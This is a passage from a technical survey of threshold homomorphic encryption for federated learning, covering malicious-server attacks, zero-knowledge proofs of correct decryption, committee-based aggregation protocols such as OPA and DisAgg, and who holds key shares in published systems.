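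The paper's protocol commits to a coefficient $a$ by publishing $g^a$, which hides $a$ only if nobody can guess it. As written, the protocol also publishes these commitments for the coefficients of a lattice key, which are small, so anyone could find the key by trying the few possible values of each coefficient. A blinded commitment $g^a h^b$, where $h$ is a second public number and $b$ is random, avoids the problem.

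### Knowing who sent a message

Commitments and proofs don't help if a party can't tell who sent them, and a server that relays every message can impersonate the parties.

Suppose party 1 wants to encrypt its re-sharing pieces, 21 and 31, for parties 2 and 3, and asks the server for those parties' encryption keys. The server can supply its own keys instead, read both pieces, re-encrypt them for the real recipients and pass them on. The line through 21 at position 2 and 31 at position 3 has height 1 at position 0, and that height is party 1's secret. If the server does the same to the other two parties, it learns the full key, even though no key holder has colluded with it and everyone's checks succeed.

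The server can also invent parties. A hospital may be told that 19 others have joined, but it can't verify that they exist. If the server controls all 19, it holds 19 key shares and knows every update except the real hospital's, so no choice of $t$ protects that hospital.

Protocols therefore assume the authenticated channels described earlier. A public-key infrastructure can provide them. Each party has a long-lived signing key, and a trusted authority confirms which key belongs to whom. *PoCoFL* assumes such channels and leaves each project to set them up.

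Whoever confirms the keys can also confirm false ones, so the company that runs the aggregation server is a poor choice for that role. Four hospitals can avoid the problem by exchanging keys at a meeting or printing the keys' fingerprints in the project contract. Thousands of phone owners can't do this, so they depend on a company or public body to confirm that each phone is real and counts only once.

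Signatures also don't stop someone from sending different signed messages to different recipients. Nguyen and colleagues assume a broadcast channel that lets the servers verify that they all received the same message. They suggest using a trusted auditor, an agreement protocol among the servers or a blockchain for this. Their timings don't include this channel.

### A different model for each party

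The server also sends out the model at the start of each round, and encryption doesn't stop it from sending different models to different parties. In 2022, Dario Pasquini and colleagues described an attack in which the server gives one party a working model and everyone else a model whose neurons never activate. The other parties' gradients are then zero, so the decrypted total is the targeted party's update, even though every party computes, encrypts and decrypts correctly.

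The parties can prevent this by checking that they all received the same model. In Mario, one server sends the model and the others send its hash. A client starts training only if at least $t-1$ of the hashes match. At most $t-1$ servers are dishonest, so if the sender is one of them, at most $t-2$ of the others are, and at least one matching hash comes from an honest server.

### Poisoned updates

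Encryption hides a harmful update from the server just as well as an honest one. If party 3 in the toy example encrypts 40 instead of 4, the total becomes 48 instead of 12, and the server sees only random-looking numbers. Without encryption, the server could notice the outlier and discard it.

A range proof lets a party show that each number in its encrypted update lies between agreed limits. Nguyen and colleagues use a method from an earlier system, ACORN, which relies on sums of squares. For whole numbers, $x$ lies between 0 and $b$ exactly when there are whole numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$ with

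$$4x(b-x) + 1 = u^2 + v^2 + w^2 .$$

Suppose the limit is 10. For an update of 5, the left side is 101, which is $10^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$. For an update of 40, it is −4799, which cannot be a sum of squares. The party proves in zero knowledge that it knows suitable squares and that its ciphertext contains the same $x$.

These proofs take a long time to produce and check for large models. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a client would need 22 seconds to produce them for a model of 16,384 weights and about 25 minutes for one with a million. Checking the proofs of 1,000 clients for the larger model would take a server nearly five minutes on four processor cores.

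*PoCoFL* also limits the sum of the squares of all the entries in an update (a norm bound), because many small changes can add up to a large one. In its threshold version, with five clients and a small image task, a client took 2.5 seconds to encrypt its update and generate the proofs. The proofs made up 200 of the 623 kB it sent.

A party can still do harm within these limits. *PoCoFL* therefore also tests rules about an update's quality, such as requiring the resulting model to do well enough on the client's own data. In one experiment, 20 of 100 clients twice submitted a model that classifies every handwritten digit as 0. After 100 rounds, accuracy was 49.4% with the rule and 33.1% without it. This version leaves the updates unencrypted. Proving compliance took 80 seconds per client even though the proof covered only four images, so the accuracy experiment applied the rule without generating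 proofs. A client could also satisfy the rule with invented data, because the proof doesn't show that the data are genuine.

### Decrypting one update instead of the total

The most direct attack on confidentiality needs no key share. After the parties upload their updates, the server should ask them to decrypt the total, (−32, 1236). Suppose it sends them party 2's ciphertext, (1733, −1235), instead. Each party multiplies −1235 by its secret and adds its smudging noise.

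| Party | Secret | Smudging noise | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | −1228 |
| 2 | −1 | −5 | 1230 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −1232 |
| Sum | 1 | 5 | −1230 |

The server computes 1733 − 1230 = 503 and rounds it to 500, which reveals that party 2's update is 5. All three key holders followed the protocol. If the server had added an encryption of zero to party 2's ciphertext, even party 2 might not have recognised it.

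Semi-honest security proofs don't cover this attack. They show that colluding parties learn nothing beyond their own data and the decrypted result, but they assume that the result is the total. CPA-D security doesn't help either, because its definition doesn't allow the attacker to request decryptions that would distinguish between the encrypted messages. It protects the key against permitted requests, so the parties have to refuse the others themselves.

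The key holders can make sure they decrypt only the total by calculating it themselves. Each party signs its ciphertext, and the server publishes the signed list. Each key holder then checks the signatures, adds up the ciphertexts and uses its key share only on that sum. The key holders should also refuse to decrypt if the list is too short. Without signatures, the server could fill the list with encryptions of zero under invented names.

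The addition takes little computation, but the downloads are large. In the 16-client setting that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed, each client would have to download 15 ciphertexts of 98 MB, or about 1.5 GB per round. A partial decryption depends only on the second half of a ciphertext, so checking only the second halves would cut the download to about 740 MB.

Mario reduces the clients' share of this traffic by giving the work to the servers that hold the key.

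1. Each client sends its ciphertext to one server, the leader, and a hash of it to the others.
2. The servers compare the hashes they received. If these differ, the client has cheated, and the servers leave out its update.
3. The leader forwards the ciphertexts, and each server checks them against the hashes. If they don't match, the leader has cheated, and the server stops. If more than $t$ servers stop, the group picks a new leader and repeats the round.
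4. Each server adds up the ciphertexts itself and helps to decrypt only that total.

With 1,000 clients and a model of 44,426 weights, each client uploaded 3.6 MB. The leader handled about 5 GB.

In *PoCoFL*, the aggregators must use every update on a public list exactly once, with the agreed weights, and provide evidence that anyone can check later. With five clients and three key-holding aggregators, combining the updates and producing the decryption shares took 31 seconds, and an independent check took 7 seconds. The leader sent about 10 MB to the other aggregators, roughly enough for all five submissions to reach each of the three. The evidence doesn't reveal whether the server left an update off the list. *PoCoFL* suggests an append-only public log, where a client can check that its update is there.

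### False partial decryptions

A key holder can also falsify the result. In the toy example, party 3's correct partial decryption of the total is 1239. If it sends 1739 instead, the parties get −32 + 1243 − 1241 + 1739 = 1709, which rounds to 17 instead of 12. Party 3 has raised the total by exactly 5 without encrypting a false update, so range and norm proofs don't detect the change.

With ElGamal, a key holder can use a method that David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published in 1992 to prove that its partial decryption is correct. Party 1 has the secret 3 and published $2^3 = 8$ during key generation. The encrypted total is the pair (4, 8), so its partial decryption should be $4^3$, which is 18 modulo 23. Party 1 has to show that the same exponent produced both 8 and 18, without revealing that exponent.

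1. Party 1 picks a random number, say 5, and sends $2^5 = 9$ and $4^5 = 12$, both modulo 23.
2. The checker sends a random challenge, say 4.
3. Party 1 replies with 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which is 6 because exponents wrap around at 11.
4. The checker verifies that $2^6 = 9 \times 8^4$ and $4^6 = 12 \times 18^4$ modulo 23. Both sides are 18 in the first equation and 2 in the second.

If party 1 had sent 12 as its partial decryption instead of 18, the decrypted total would be 2 instead of 6. The right-hand side of the second equation would then be $12 \times 12^4 = 18$ instead of 2, so the check would fail. A cheater can pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible with realistically large numbers. In practice, parties derive the challenge from a hash of the earlier messages, so they don't have to wait for a reply. The three key-holding aggregators in *PoCoFL* attach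 such a proof to every partial decryption.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (Wang, Han and Meng, 2025) uses the same kind of proof in a system called VTSAFL. The system uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals only a chosen weighted sum of the encrypted updates. Each aggregator holds a share of that key, and any $t$ of them can produce the sum. The clients check the proofs, discard results that fail and combine the rest. Every ciphertext carries a label for its training round, so an aggregator can't mix in one from an earlier round.

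The proofs add little overhead. Verification took 0.8 milliseconds with 5 clients and 1.7 milliseconds with 100. On a handwritten-digit task with 50 clients, VTSAFL took about 41% less time than TAPFed, an earlier system without verification, because VTSAFL's keys and partial results don't grow with the number of clients.

VTSAFL depends on a trusted authority that generates and distributes all the keys. The authority must also approve the weights that an aggregator requests, because the weights 0, 1 and 0 would reveal party 2's individual update. The proofs detect only tampering by aggregators, so a client can still submit a harmful update.

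Lattice schemes need a more complicated proof because every partial decryption contains random noise. The key holder must show that $h_i = c_1 \ell_i \tilde s_i + \eta_i$ holds for some noise $\eta_i$ within the agreed limits, without revealing the noise or the key share. Nguyen and colleagues rewrite this polynomial equation so that a checker can test it at one random point. The test works because two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. A range proof then shows that the noise is within the limits.

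With 1,000 clients and 44,426 weights, secure aggregation in Mario took 0.18 seconds when everyone was honest and 11.4 seconds with protection against dishonest servers. Adding the proofs about the clients' updates raised this to 123 seconds.

### Detecting cheating or finishing anyway

Proofs reveal false partial decryptions, but the group still needs enough correct ones to decrypt the total. *Helen* (2019), a system for training linear models with protection against malicious parties, requires every party to take part in decryption, so any one of them can stop it by refusing. Cryptographers call this security with abort, meaning honest parties never accept a wrong result but may get none. A party that receives the others' partial decryptions before sending its own may read the total first.

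The stronger guarantee is guaranteed output delivery, or robustness, which means that honest parties always get the correct result. Malicious key holders can both collude and refuse to decrypt, so if there are $c$ of them, they count on both sides of the earlier condition for the threshold:

$$c + 1 \le t \le N - c , \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad N \ge 2c + 1 .$$

The group therefore needs an honest majority. With 20 key holders, it can withstand at most nine cheaters, and only if $t$ is 10 or 11.

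This assumes that the group can tell which partial decryptions are false. Trying one decryptor set after another until the result looks plausible cannot safely replace proofs, because partial decryptions for different sets can expose the key.

Mario keeps updates confidential against up to $t-1$ dishonest servers, as long as at least two clients are honest, and delivers a correct total if fewer than half of the servers are dishonest. Each server chooses $t$ servers to help it decrypt, checks their proofs and replaces any server whose proof fails. In simulations with 30 servers, 16 of them honest, this took about three replacement rounds. Each client then collects a hash of the total from every server and downloads the total from a server that reported the most common hash.

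Mario's published design shouldn't be used unchanged, however. It builds on the 2023 threshold scheme of Mouchet and colleagues, and its servers decrypt the same total with several different decryptor sets, which the 2026 key-recovery attack exploits. Its partial decryptions also contain only the small noise used in ordinary encryption, instead of proper smudging noise. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found a security flaw in their original protocol.

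Smart's *Practical and Efficient FHE-based MPC* describes a general protocol for joint computation on encrypted data that stays robust when participants actively cheat. For a few hospitals that know each other, security with abort may be enough, because a hospital can expect the others to exclude it if a proof shows that it cheated. A service with thousands of anonymous clients can't rely on exclusion, because an excluded client can return under another name unless someone checks identities.

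## Who holds the key shares in published systems, and whom must participants trust?

Published systems give the key shares to all the clients, a committee of clients, a few servers or an outside key service. Hospitals can each hold a share, but phones connect too irregularly, so a smaller group has to decrypt for them. Participants always have to trust that fewer share holders than the decryption threshold will collude. Most systems also require them to trust another party, such as a dealer to delete the key or a server to pick the committee fairly.

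### Every client holds a share

If every client holds a share, the group doesn't need a trusted outsider, but each client must help create the key and be available for decryption.

Sav and colleagues designed Poseidon for groups, such as a few dozen hospitals, in which each member trusts only itself. Their security analysis assumes semi-honest parties, all but one of whom may collude, so decryption requires all N parties. The parties must also refresh the encrypted model throughout training. Ten parties took 8.7 minutes to train a small network on 30,000 records with 23 features each, whereas the image networks described earlier took hours or days. The overhead grows linearly with the number of parties. Poseidon's predecessor, SPINDLE, could fit only simpler models such as logistic regression.

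In MOSAIC-FL, each client trains on an unencrypted model and encrypts only its update, which is much faster than training on an encrypted model. Every client holds a key share, and any $t$ clients can decrypt together. Each client runs three isolated programs. One trains the model, one does the cryptography, and an orchestrator passes data between them and handles all outside communication. The training program therefore never handles the key share.

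Largillier and colleagues tested MOSAIC-FL on two tasks with four clients and $t = 3$. The first was to recognise handwritten letters and digits in EMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 images divided among the clients by writer, using a model with 428,000 weights. The second was to identify the molecular subtype of breast tumours from the activity of about 20,000 genes, using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas and a model with 679,000 weights. Over 100 rounds, accuracy was practically the same with and without encryption. The table shows the average time per round in seconds.

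| | EMNIST, no encryption | EMNIST, threshold key | Breast cancer, no encryption | Breast cancer, threshold key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | 5.39 | 5.38 | 71.30 | 70.19 |
| Encryption | – | 0.60 | – | 0.97 |
| Adding up the updates | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Decryption | – | 2.09 | – | 3.26 |
| Network and waiting | 5.17 | 9.14 | 87.87 | 92.35 |
| Total | 10.56 | 17.30 | 159.17 | 167.05 |

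On EMNIST, encryption added 6.7 seconds, about 2.8 from the cryptographic steps and the rest from more communication and waiting. The overhead was 64% for the small image classifier but 5% for the cancer model, which took much longer to train. All the clients ran on one computer, so slower connections between real hospitals would add to these times.

MOSAIC-FL depends on participants not colluding. Largillier and colleagues also assume that the clients have already run some agreement protocol to produce the common random value behind the public key. As explained earlier, a party that controls this value could plant a trapdoor in it.

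The third condition concerns smudging noise. Largillier and colleagues state that they add enough to prevent key recovery, but their formulas draw it from the ordinary error distribution. The usual 128-bit rule requires noise $2^{64}$ times as large as a ciphertext's error, which would make the weights unreadable at the paper's scale of $2^{45}$. The experiments must therefore have used far less noise, and anyone who adopts the design should check this setting first.

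*An Ultra-Robust Privacy Preserving Scheme for Federated Learning using Distributed Homomorphic Encryption* (Mastour, Sliman and colleagues, 2026) presents RRFL-DHE, which combines distributed encryption with threshold secret sharing. The system includes a protocol for dropouts, and its security proof covers a semi-honest server. On two standard image sets, its accuracy was within 1% of ordinary federated averaging and about 15% higher than that of xMK-CKKS, the n-of-n scheme by Ma and colleagues. Encrypted addition should hardly affect accuracy, so the gap with xMK-CKKS probably comes from the settings of the comparison rather than from better key sharing.

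*FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a threshold key as an option. It uses Shamir's method, which PALISADE, the predecessor of OpenFHE, already supported. The benchmark of this option used two parties, which is enough to measure overhead, but each party could recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

FedML-HE's main contribution is to encrypt only part of each update, which would also reduce the work of joint decryption. Encrypting everything increased the size of an update from 418 MB to 6.78 GB for the language model BERT, and from 13.5 GB to 417 GB for Llama 2, which has 6.74 billion weights.

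1. Each client estimates how much each weight's gradient reveals about its training data, and encrypts these estimates.
2. The server adds up the encrypted estimates, and the group uses the total to choose the most revealing weights.
3. In every round, clients encrypt only those weights and send the others in the clear.

For an image model with 86 million weights, encrypting 10% of the weights instead of all of them cut the update from 5.35 GB to 844 MB and the processing time from 113 to 31 seconds. In a reconstruction attack on a small image classifier, encrypting the most revealing 10% of the weights stopped the attack, but randomly chosen weights began to protect the images only when 42.5% were encrypted. For text, encrypting the most revealing 30% gave better protection than encrypting a random 75%.

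The server can read everything the clients leave unencrypted. The image test used a 2019 attack, and newer attacks may succeed with less unencrypted data. Jin and colleagues also give a formal privacy guarantee for partial encryption, but it applies only if clients add random noise to the unencrypted weights, a step that is optional in their training procedure.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues mention that a collective key also lets the server compute more than an average, whereas only averaging is efficient with multi-key encryption. For example, the server could compute the median of the encrypted updates, which a single extreme update hardly affects. But a median requires multiplications, so the parties would need evaluation keys and much larger ciphertexts.

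### Why phones need a committee

Giving every client a share becomes impractical for large groups. Each party's re-sharing traffic, about 4 MB in the earlier group of 20, grows with the number of parties, so with 100,000 phones each would have to send 22 GB. A phone that joined the next day would also have no share.

Several protocols choose a committee from the clients to help the server recover the sum of the clients' updates. The other clients each send one message per round and can then disconnect. In some of these protocols, the committee members hold shares of a decryption key and use them to decrypt the encrypted sum. In others, clients hide their updates with random masks, and the committee helps the server remove the sum of the masks.

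*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) uses masks. The name stands for One-shot Private Aggregation, "one-shot" because each client and committee member sends only one message per round.

1. Each client draws a short random seed and expands it into a mask as long as its update. It adds the mask to the update and sends the result to the server.
2. The client splits the seed with Shamir's method, encrypts one piece for each committee member and sends these through the server.
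3. Each committee member adds up the pieces it received and sends the sum to the server.
4. The server reconstructs the sum of the seeds, expands it into the sum of the masks and subtracts that from the sum of the masked updates.

This works only if expanding the sum of the seeds gives the sum of the masks. In a toy version modulo 10007, each mask is 1234 times its seed. The updates are 3, 5 and 4, as before, and any two of three helpers can reconstruct the sum of the seeds.

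| Client | Update | Seed | Mask | Masked update | Piece for helper 1 | Piece for helper 2 | Piece for helper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2468 | 2471 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 8638 | 8643 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4936 | 4940 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Sum | 12 | 13 | 6035 | 6047 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

If helper 3 never answers, the server uses the Lagrange weights 2 and −1 to get the sum of the seeds, 2 × 19 − 25 = 13. It then computes 13 × 1234, which is 6035 modulo 10007, and subtracts this from 6047 to get 12. Neither the server nor any one helper learns an individual seed.

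In the toy version, anyone who learned a mask could divide it by 1234 to find the seed. OPA instead multiplies the seed by a large table of public random numbers and rounds the results. Recovering the seed from the rounded values is closely related to the Learning with Errors problem. Because of the rounding, the masks no longer add up exactly, so the clients scale their updates to leave room for a small error.

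Clients draw new seeds in every round, so OPA has no lasting decryption key. Someone who steals enough helpers' pieces from one round can unmask only that round's updates, and would also need the masked updates, which the server holds.

### Choosing the committee

A server that could choose the committee freely could pick members who would collude with it. To prevent this, OPA follows Flamingo, an earlier committee protocol, in using a randomness beacon, a public source of random numbers that nobody controls. Every client can use the beacon to check who belongs to the committee.

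Even a fairly drawn committee can have too many corrupt members by chance. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou require that corrupt and absent members together make up less than a third of the committee. Suppose that an attacker owns 10% of all phones and nobody is absent. A random committee of 30 has at least 10 corrupt members about once in 2,200 draws, so the chance of this happening at least once in 250 rounds is about 11%. In a committee of 100, a third or more of the members are corrupt only about once in 14 billion draws.

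The one-third limit is stricter than for an ordinary threshold key because a malicious server may ask for two totals that differ by one client and subtract them. In a committee of 30 with 9 corrupt members, where reconstructing a total takes 20 answers, the server needs 40 answers for two totals. The 21 honest members answer once each and the 9 corrupt members answer twice, which gives only 39, so the server can reconstruct at most one total. If the corrupt members refuse to answer, the 21 honest members are still enough to reconstruct it.

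The committee also helps against a server that sends different models to different clients. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou suggest that each client combine a hash of the current model with the public random table. Clients with different models would then use different tables, and their masks would no longer match the sum of the seeds.

Their proof assumes that the attacker chooses in advance whom to corrupt. Committee members are publicly known, so an attacker could try to hack or bribe them during the round, although a new committee takes over in the next one. Other protocols, called YOSO ("you only speak once"), keep each member's identity secret until it has sent its message. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou consider them far too slow for adding up model updates.

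They also describe a variant in which the server contributes a key of its own to each mask. The committee then can't unmask updates even if every member is corrupt, as long as the server is honest. Each member's work grows with the length of the update, so they recommend this variant only for short updates.

### What a committee costs

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare their own protocol, OPA, with three competing committee protocols, Flamingo, LERNA and Willow, although Polychroniadou also worked on Flamingo.

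Flamingo's committee members, called decryptors, serve for many training rounds. Setup takes four rounds of messages, and each training round takes three more. Nguyen and colleagues object that key generation requires a predefined set of parties, which suits a changing population of phones poorly.

In LERNA, every client secret-shares a long-term key among a fixed committee and then sends one message per training round. The committee normally needs about 16,000 members. With 20,000 clients and an update of 50,000 numbers, each client sends about 2 GB during set-up and then 0.91 MB per round. An OPA client sends 2.36 MB per round and has no set-up, so a LERNA client sends less data in total only after more than 1,300 rounds. LERNA's committee must remain available throughout those rounds.

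Willow is the closest of the three to the threshold schemes described earlier. Its clients encrypt their updates, and a fixed committee jointly decrypts the total, so a client's message doesn't grow with the size of the committee. The committee needs two rounds of messages to create its keys and two more to decrypt. The second decryption round makes up for members who have dropped out by revealing their secret keys to the server. Verifiers, who can also be committee members, check that the server behaves correctly. According to Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, it is unclear how to use Willow for many training rounds without repeating the set-up each time.

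With 1,000 clients, OPA's server needed 0.31 seconds of computing, far less than the servers in the other protocols tested. The public random table grows with the model, however, because it has 2,048 entries for every weight. At 128 bits per entry, a model with 1.1 million weights needs a table of about 36 GB. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DISAGG*, left OPA out of their tests at that size because it needed too much memory.

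### Sharing the update instead of a key

In DisAgg, a protocol by Mehmood and colleagues, each client splits the update itself with a variant of Shamir's method, so the update needs no mask or key. The client sends one encrypted piece to each committee member, called an Aggregator. The Aggregators add up their pieces, and the server combines these sums into the total.

In the toy example, clients with updates 3, 5 and 4 could use lines with slopes 1, 2 and 3. Aggregator 1 receives 4, 7 and 7, which sum to 18, and Aggregator 2 receives 5, 9 and 10, which sum to 24. The server computes 2 × 18 − 24 = 12.

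DisAgg is faster than OPA because ordinary clients and the server do much less arithmetic. Mehmood and colleagues simulated one round with 100,000 clients and a model of 100,000 weights. The table shows the times in seconds, with client and committee member times averaged.

| | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 50.98 | 14.00 |
| Client: computing | 27.84 | 6.21 |
| Client: communication | 6.93 | 13.64 |
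| Committee: computing | 0.17 | 18.83 |
| Committee: communication | 1.15 | 3.74 |
| Server: computing | 211.19 | 8.89 |
| Total | 298.30 | 65.33 |

Mehmood and colleagues simulated the 100,000 clients with thirty processes on one machine and estimated the communication times from typical 5G speeds. Their model was also small, with about a sixteenth as many weights as the one in the benchmark by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues.

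The Aggregators do more of the work, and for large models it is too much for a phone. With a million clients and a million weights, each Aggregator in the fastest configuration would download more than 12 GB per round, compared with about 32 MB in OPA. Downloading 12 GB takes ten minutes at the assumed speed of 20 MB per second. A larger committee can cut each Aggregator's download to about 269 MB, and the system would still be an estimated three times as fast as OPA.

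Slow connections weaken the advantage further. In a test with 100 clients, 10% of them on 3G, DisAgg was slower than OPA when the server waited for every client. It became faster when the server treated the slow clients as dropouts, which lowered accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 rounds.

Participants also have to trust the committee more. In the toy example, Aggregators 1 and 2 hold the pieces 7 and 9 of client 2's update. If they combine these pieces, they can calculate the update, 2 × 7 − 9 = 5, without the server's help. In OPA, the same two committee members would learn only client 2's seed and would still need the masked update from the server.

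Mehmood and colleagues choose the committee size so that the chance of too many corrupt members is below $2^{-40}$ in each round. By default they assume that 10% of clients collude and 10% drop out, and like OPA they require corrupt and absent members together to make up less than a third of the committee. Their main analysis assumes a semi-honest server that picks the Aggregators honestly. They recommend a randomness beacon for anyone who doubts that the server will do so.

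They describe the protection as information-theoretic, meaning that an attacker with too few pieces learns nothing, even with unlimited computing power. This applies to the pieces themselves, but they travel through the server under Diffie–Hellman encryption, so a server that stored the encrypted pieces could read them later with a large quantum computer.

### A few servers

Projects can also give the key shares to several servers, which stay online more reliably than phones. Clients then hold no shares and serve on no committee, but someone has to find operators who won't collude. Sav and colleagues point out that outside servers contribute no data and gain nothing from the model, so only the risk to their reputation deters them from cheating. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou think independence between servers is hard to guarantee in practice.

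Mario, a system by Nguyen and colleagues, allows any number of servers, and they create the key together without a dealer. Each client uploads its encrypted update once. In older multi-server systems such as Prio+ and Elsa, a client splits its update and sends a piece to every server, so its traffic grows with the number of servers. Nguyen and colleagues report that Mario ran 3.4 times as fast as Elsa, which supports only two servers, and 283 times as fast as Prio+.

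Any number of clients and up to $n-t$ of the $n$ servers can drop out of Mario. Clients don't have to finish at the same time, because the servers can store updates as they arrive and decrypt a total once they have enough. A late update counts towards a later total.

New servers can join without changing the public key. In the 2-of-3 toy example, the key shares are 61, 121 and 181, which lie on the line 1 + 60X. A server at position 4 should receive 241, which servers 1 and 2 can compute as −2 × 61 + 3 × 121. If they sent the terms −122 and 363 directly, the new server could divide −122 by −2 and learn server 1's share. Server 1 therefore adds 500 to its term, and server 2 subtracts 500 from its own. The new server receives 378 and −137, which still add up to 241.

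The servers can also refresh their shares by adding points on a random line through 0. If these points are 5, 10 and 15, the new shares are 66, 131 and 196, and the key is still 2 × 66 − 131 = 1. An attacker who stole the share 61 before the refresh and 131 afterwards gets 2 × 61 − 131 = −9 instead of the key. If new servers could add more colluders, the servers can raise the threshold by using a curve of higher degree instead of a line. Both steps protect the key only if the servers delete their old shares, because any two old shares still give the key.

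Nguyen and colleagues assume that the same servers remain malicious throughout, and suggest refreshing the shares every few rounds to relax this assumption. Mario's decryption step also needs the repairs described earlier. Proper smudging noise requires larger ciphertexts, so repairing it would probably make Mario lose some of its speed advantage.

The *PoCoFL* prototype needs all three of its aggregators to decrypt, so the project can't get a total if one is absent. The prototype also relies on a trusted dealer to create the key shares, and the aggregators' proofs don't cover the dealer. A real project would have to replace the dealer with distributed key generation or find a dealer that all the clients trust.

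### An outside key service

With a key service, clients don't have to create a key together. By default, FedML-HE uses a trusted key authority, a separate server that generates one key pair and sends the secret key to every client. Jin and colleagues assume that this server never colludes with the aggregation server. They also acknowledge that, as is usual with a shared key, the aggregation server must not collude with any client.

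The two-server version in the appendix to *SenseCrypt* removes the need to trust every client with a private key, but participants must trust that the two servers won't collude.

Participants in VTSAFL rely on the key authority throughout training, not just during set-up, because it has to approve the weights used in each total.

A key service is convenient when the participants are already accountable to the same institution, but an attacker who breaks into it may get the whole key. Running it in the same company's cloud account as the aggregation server would remove the separation between the two that these designs assume.

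### What common software offers

Popular federated learning software has concentrated on single-key encryption. Largillier and colleagues compared their system, MOSAIC-FL, with Flower, FATE and PySyft, and listed no threshold encryption in the other three. According to their comparison, Flower supports single-key encryption through a plug-in for TenSEAL, a Python library for homomorphic encryption. PySyft also uses TenSEAL, and FATE uses Paillier. In 2023, Jin and colleagues listed no threshold key management in IBM's federated learning software or NVIDIA FLARE. Both teams were presenting competing systems, and these features can change between releases.

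The NVIDIA code described earlier gives every client the complete secret key, which is consistent with that listing. A team can get threshold decryption from Lattigo or OpenFHE, but it has to add the key generation, authenticated messages, decryptor selection and retry rules itself. Mistakes in decryptor selection or the retry rules can expose the key.

The evidence for threshold systems comes mostly from laboratory tests. MOSAIC-FL's clients shared one computer, Narasimhan's three hospitals were objects in one program, and DisAgg's phones were simulated processes. These tests measure the arithmetic well but provide little evidence about hospital firewalls, lost key shares or staff who have to approve a decryption. These problems may cause more trouble in a real project than a few extra seconds per round.

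### The designs compared

| System | Who holds the shares | Whom the security analysis covers | What else participants rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | All N parties | Up to N − 1 semi-honest colluders | Every party stays online |
| MOSAIC-FL | All clients, any $t$ decrypt | Semi-honest server and clients that don't collude | Fair common randomness and enough smudging noise |
| RRFL-DHE | The clients | Semi-honest server | The server follows the protocol |
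| FedML-HE, threshold option | The clients | Semi-honest server and a limited number of clients | Unencrypted weights reveal little |
| FedML-HE, default | Nobody; every client has the full key | Semi-honest server or clients, but not both together | An honest key authority |
| Flamingo, LERNA, Willow | A long-lived committee | Server with a limited part of the committee | The committee remains available |
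| OPA | A new committee each round, with shares of the seeds | Malicious server, clients and committee members; under a third of the committee corrupt or absent | A randomness beacon and verified identities |
| DisAgg | A new committee each round, with shares of the updates | Semi-honest server and a limited number of clients | Fair choice of committee |
| Mario | Several servers, any $t$ decrypt | Up to $t-1$ malicious servers and all but two clients | Independent operators and a repaired decryption step |
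| *PoCoFL* prototype | Three aggregators, all needed | Up to two colluding aggregators | A dealer who deletes the key |
| *SenseCrypt*, appendix | Two servers | Colluding clients | The two servers don't collude |
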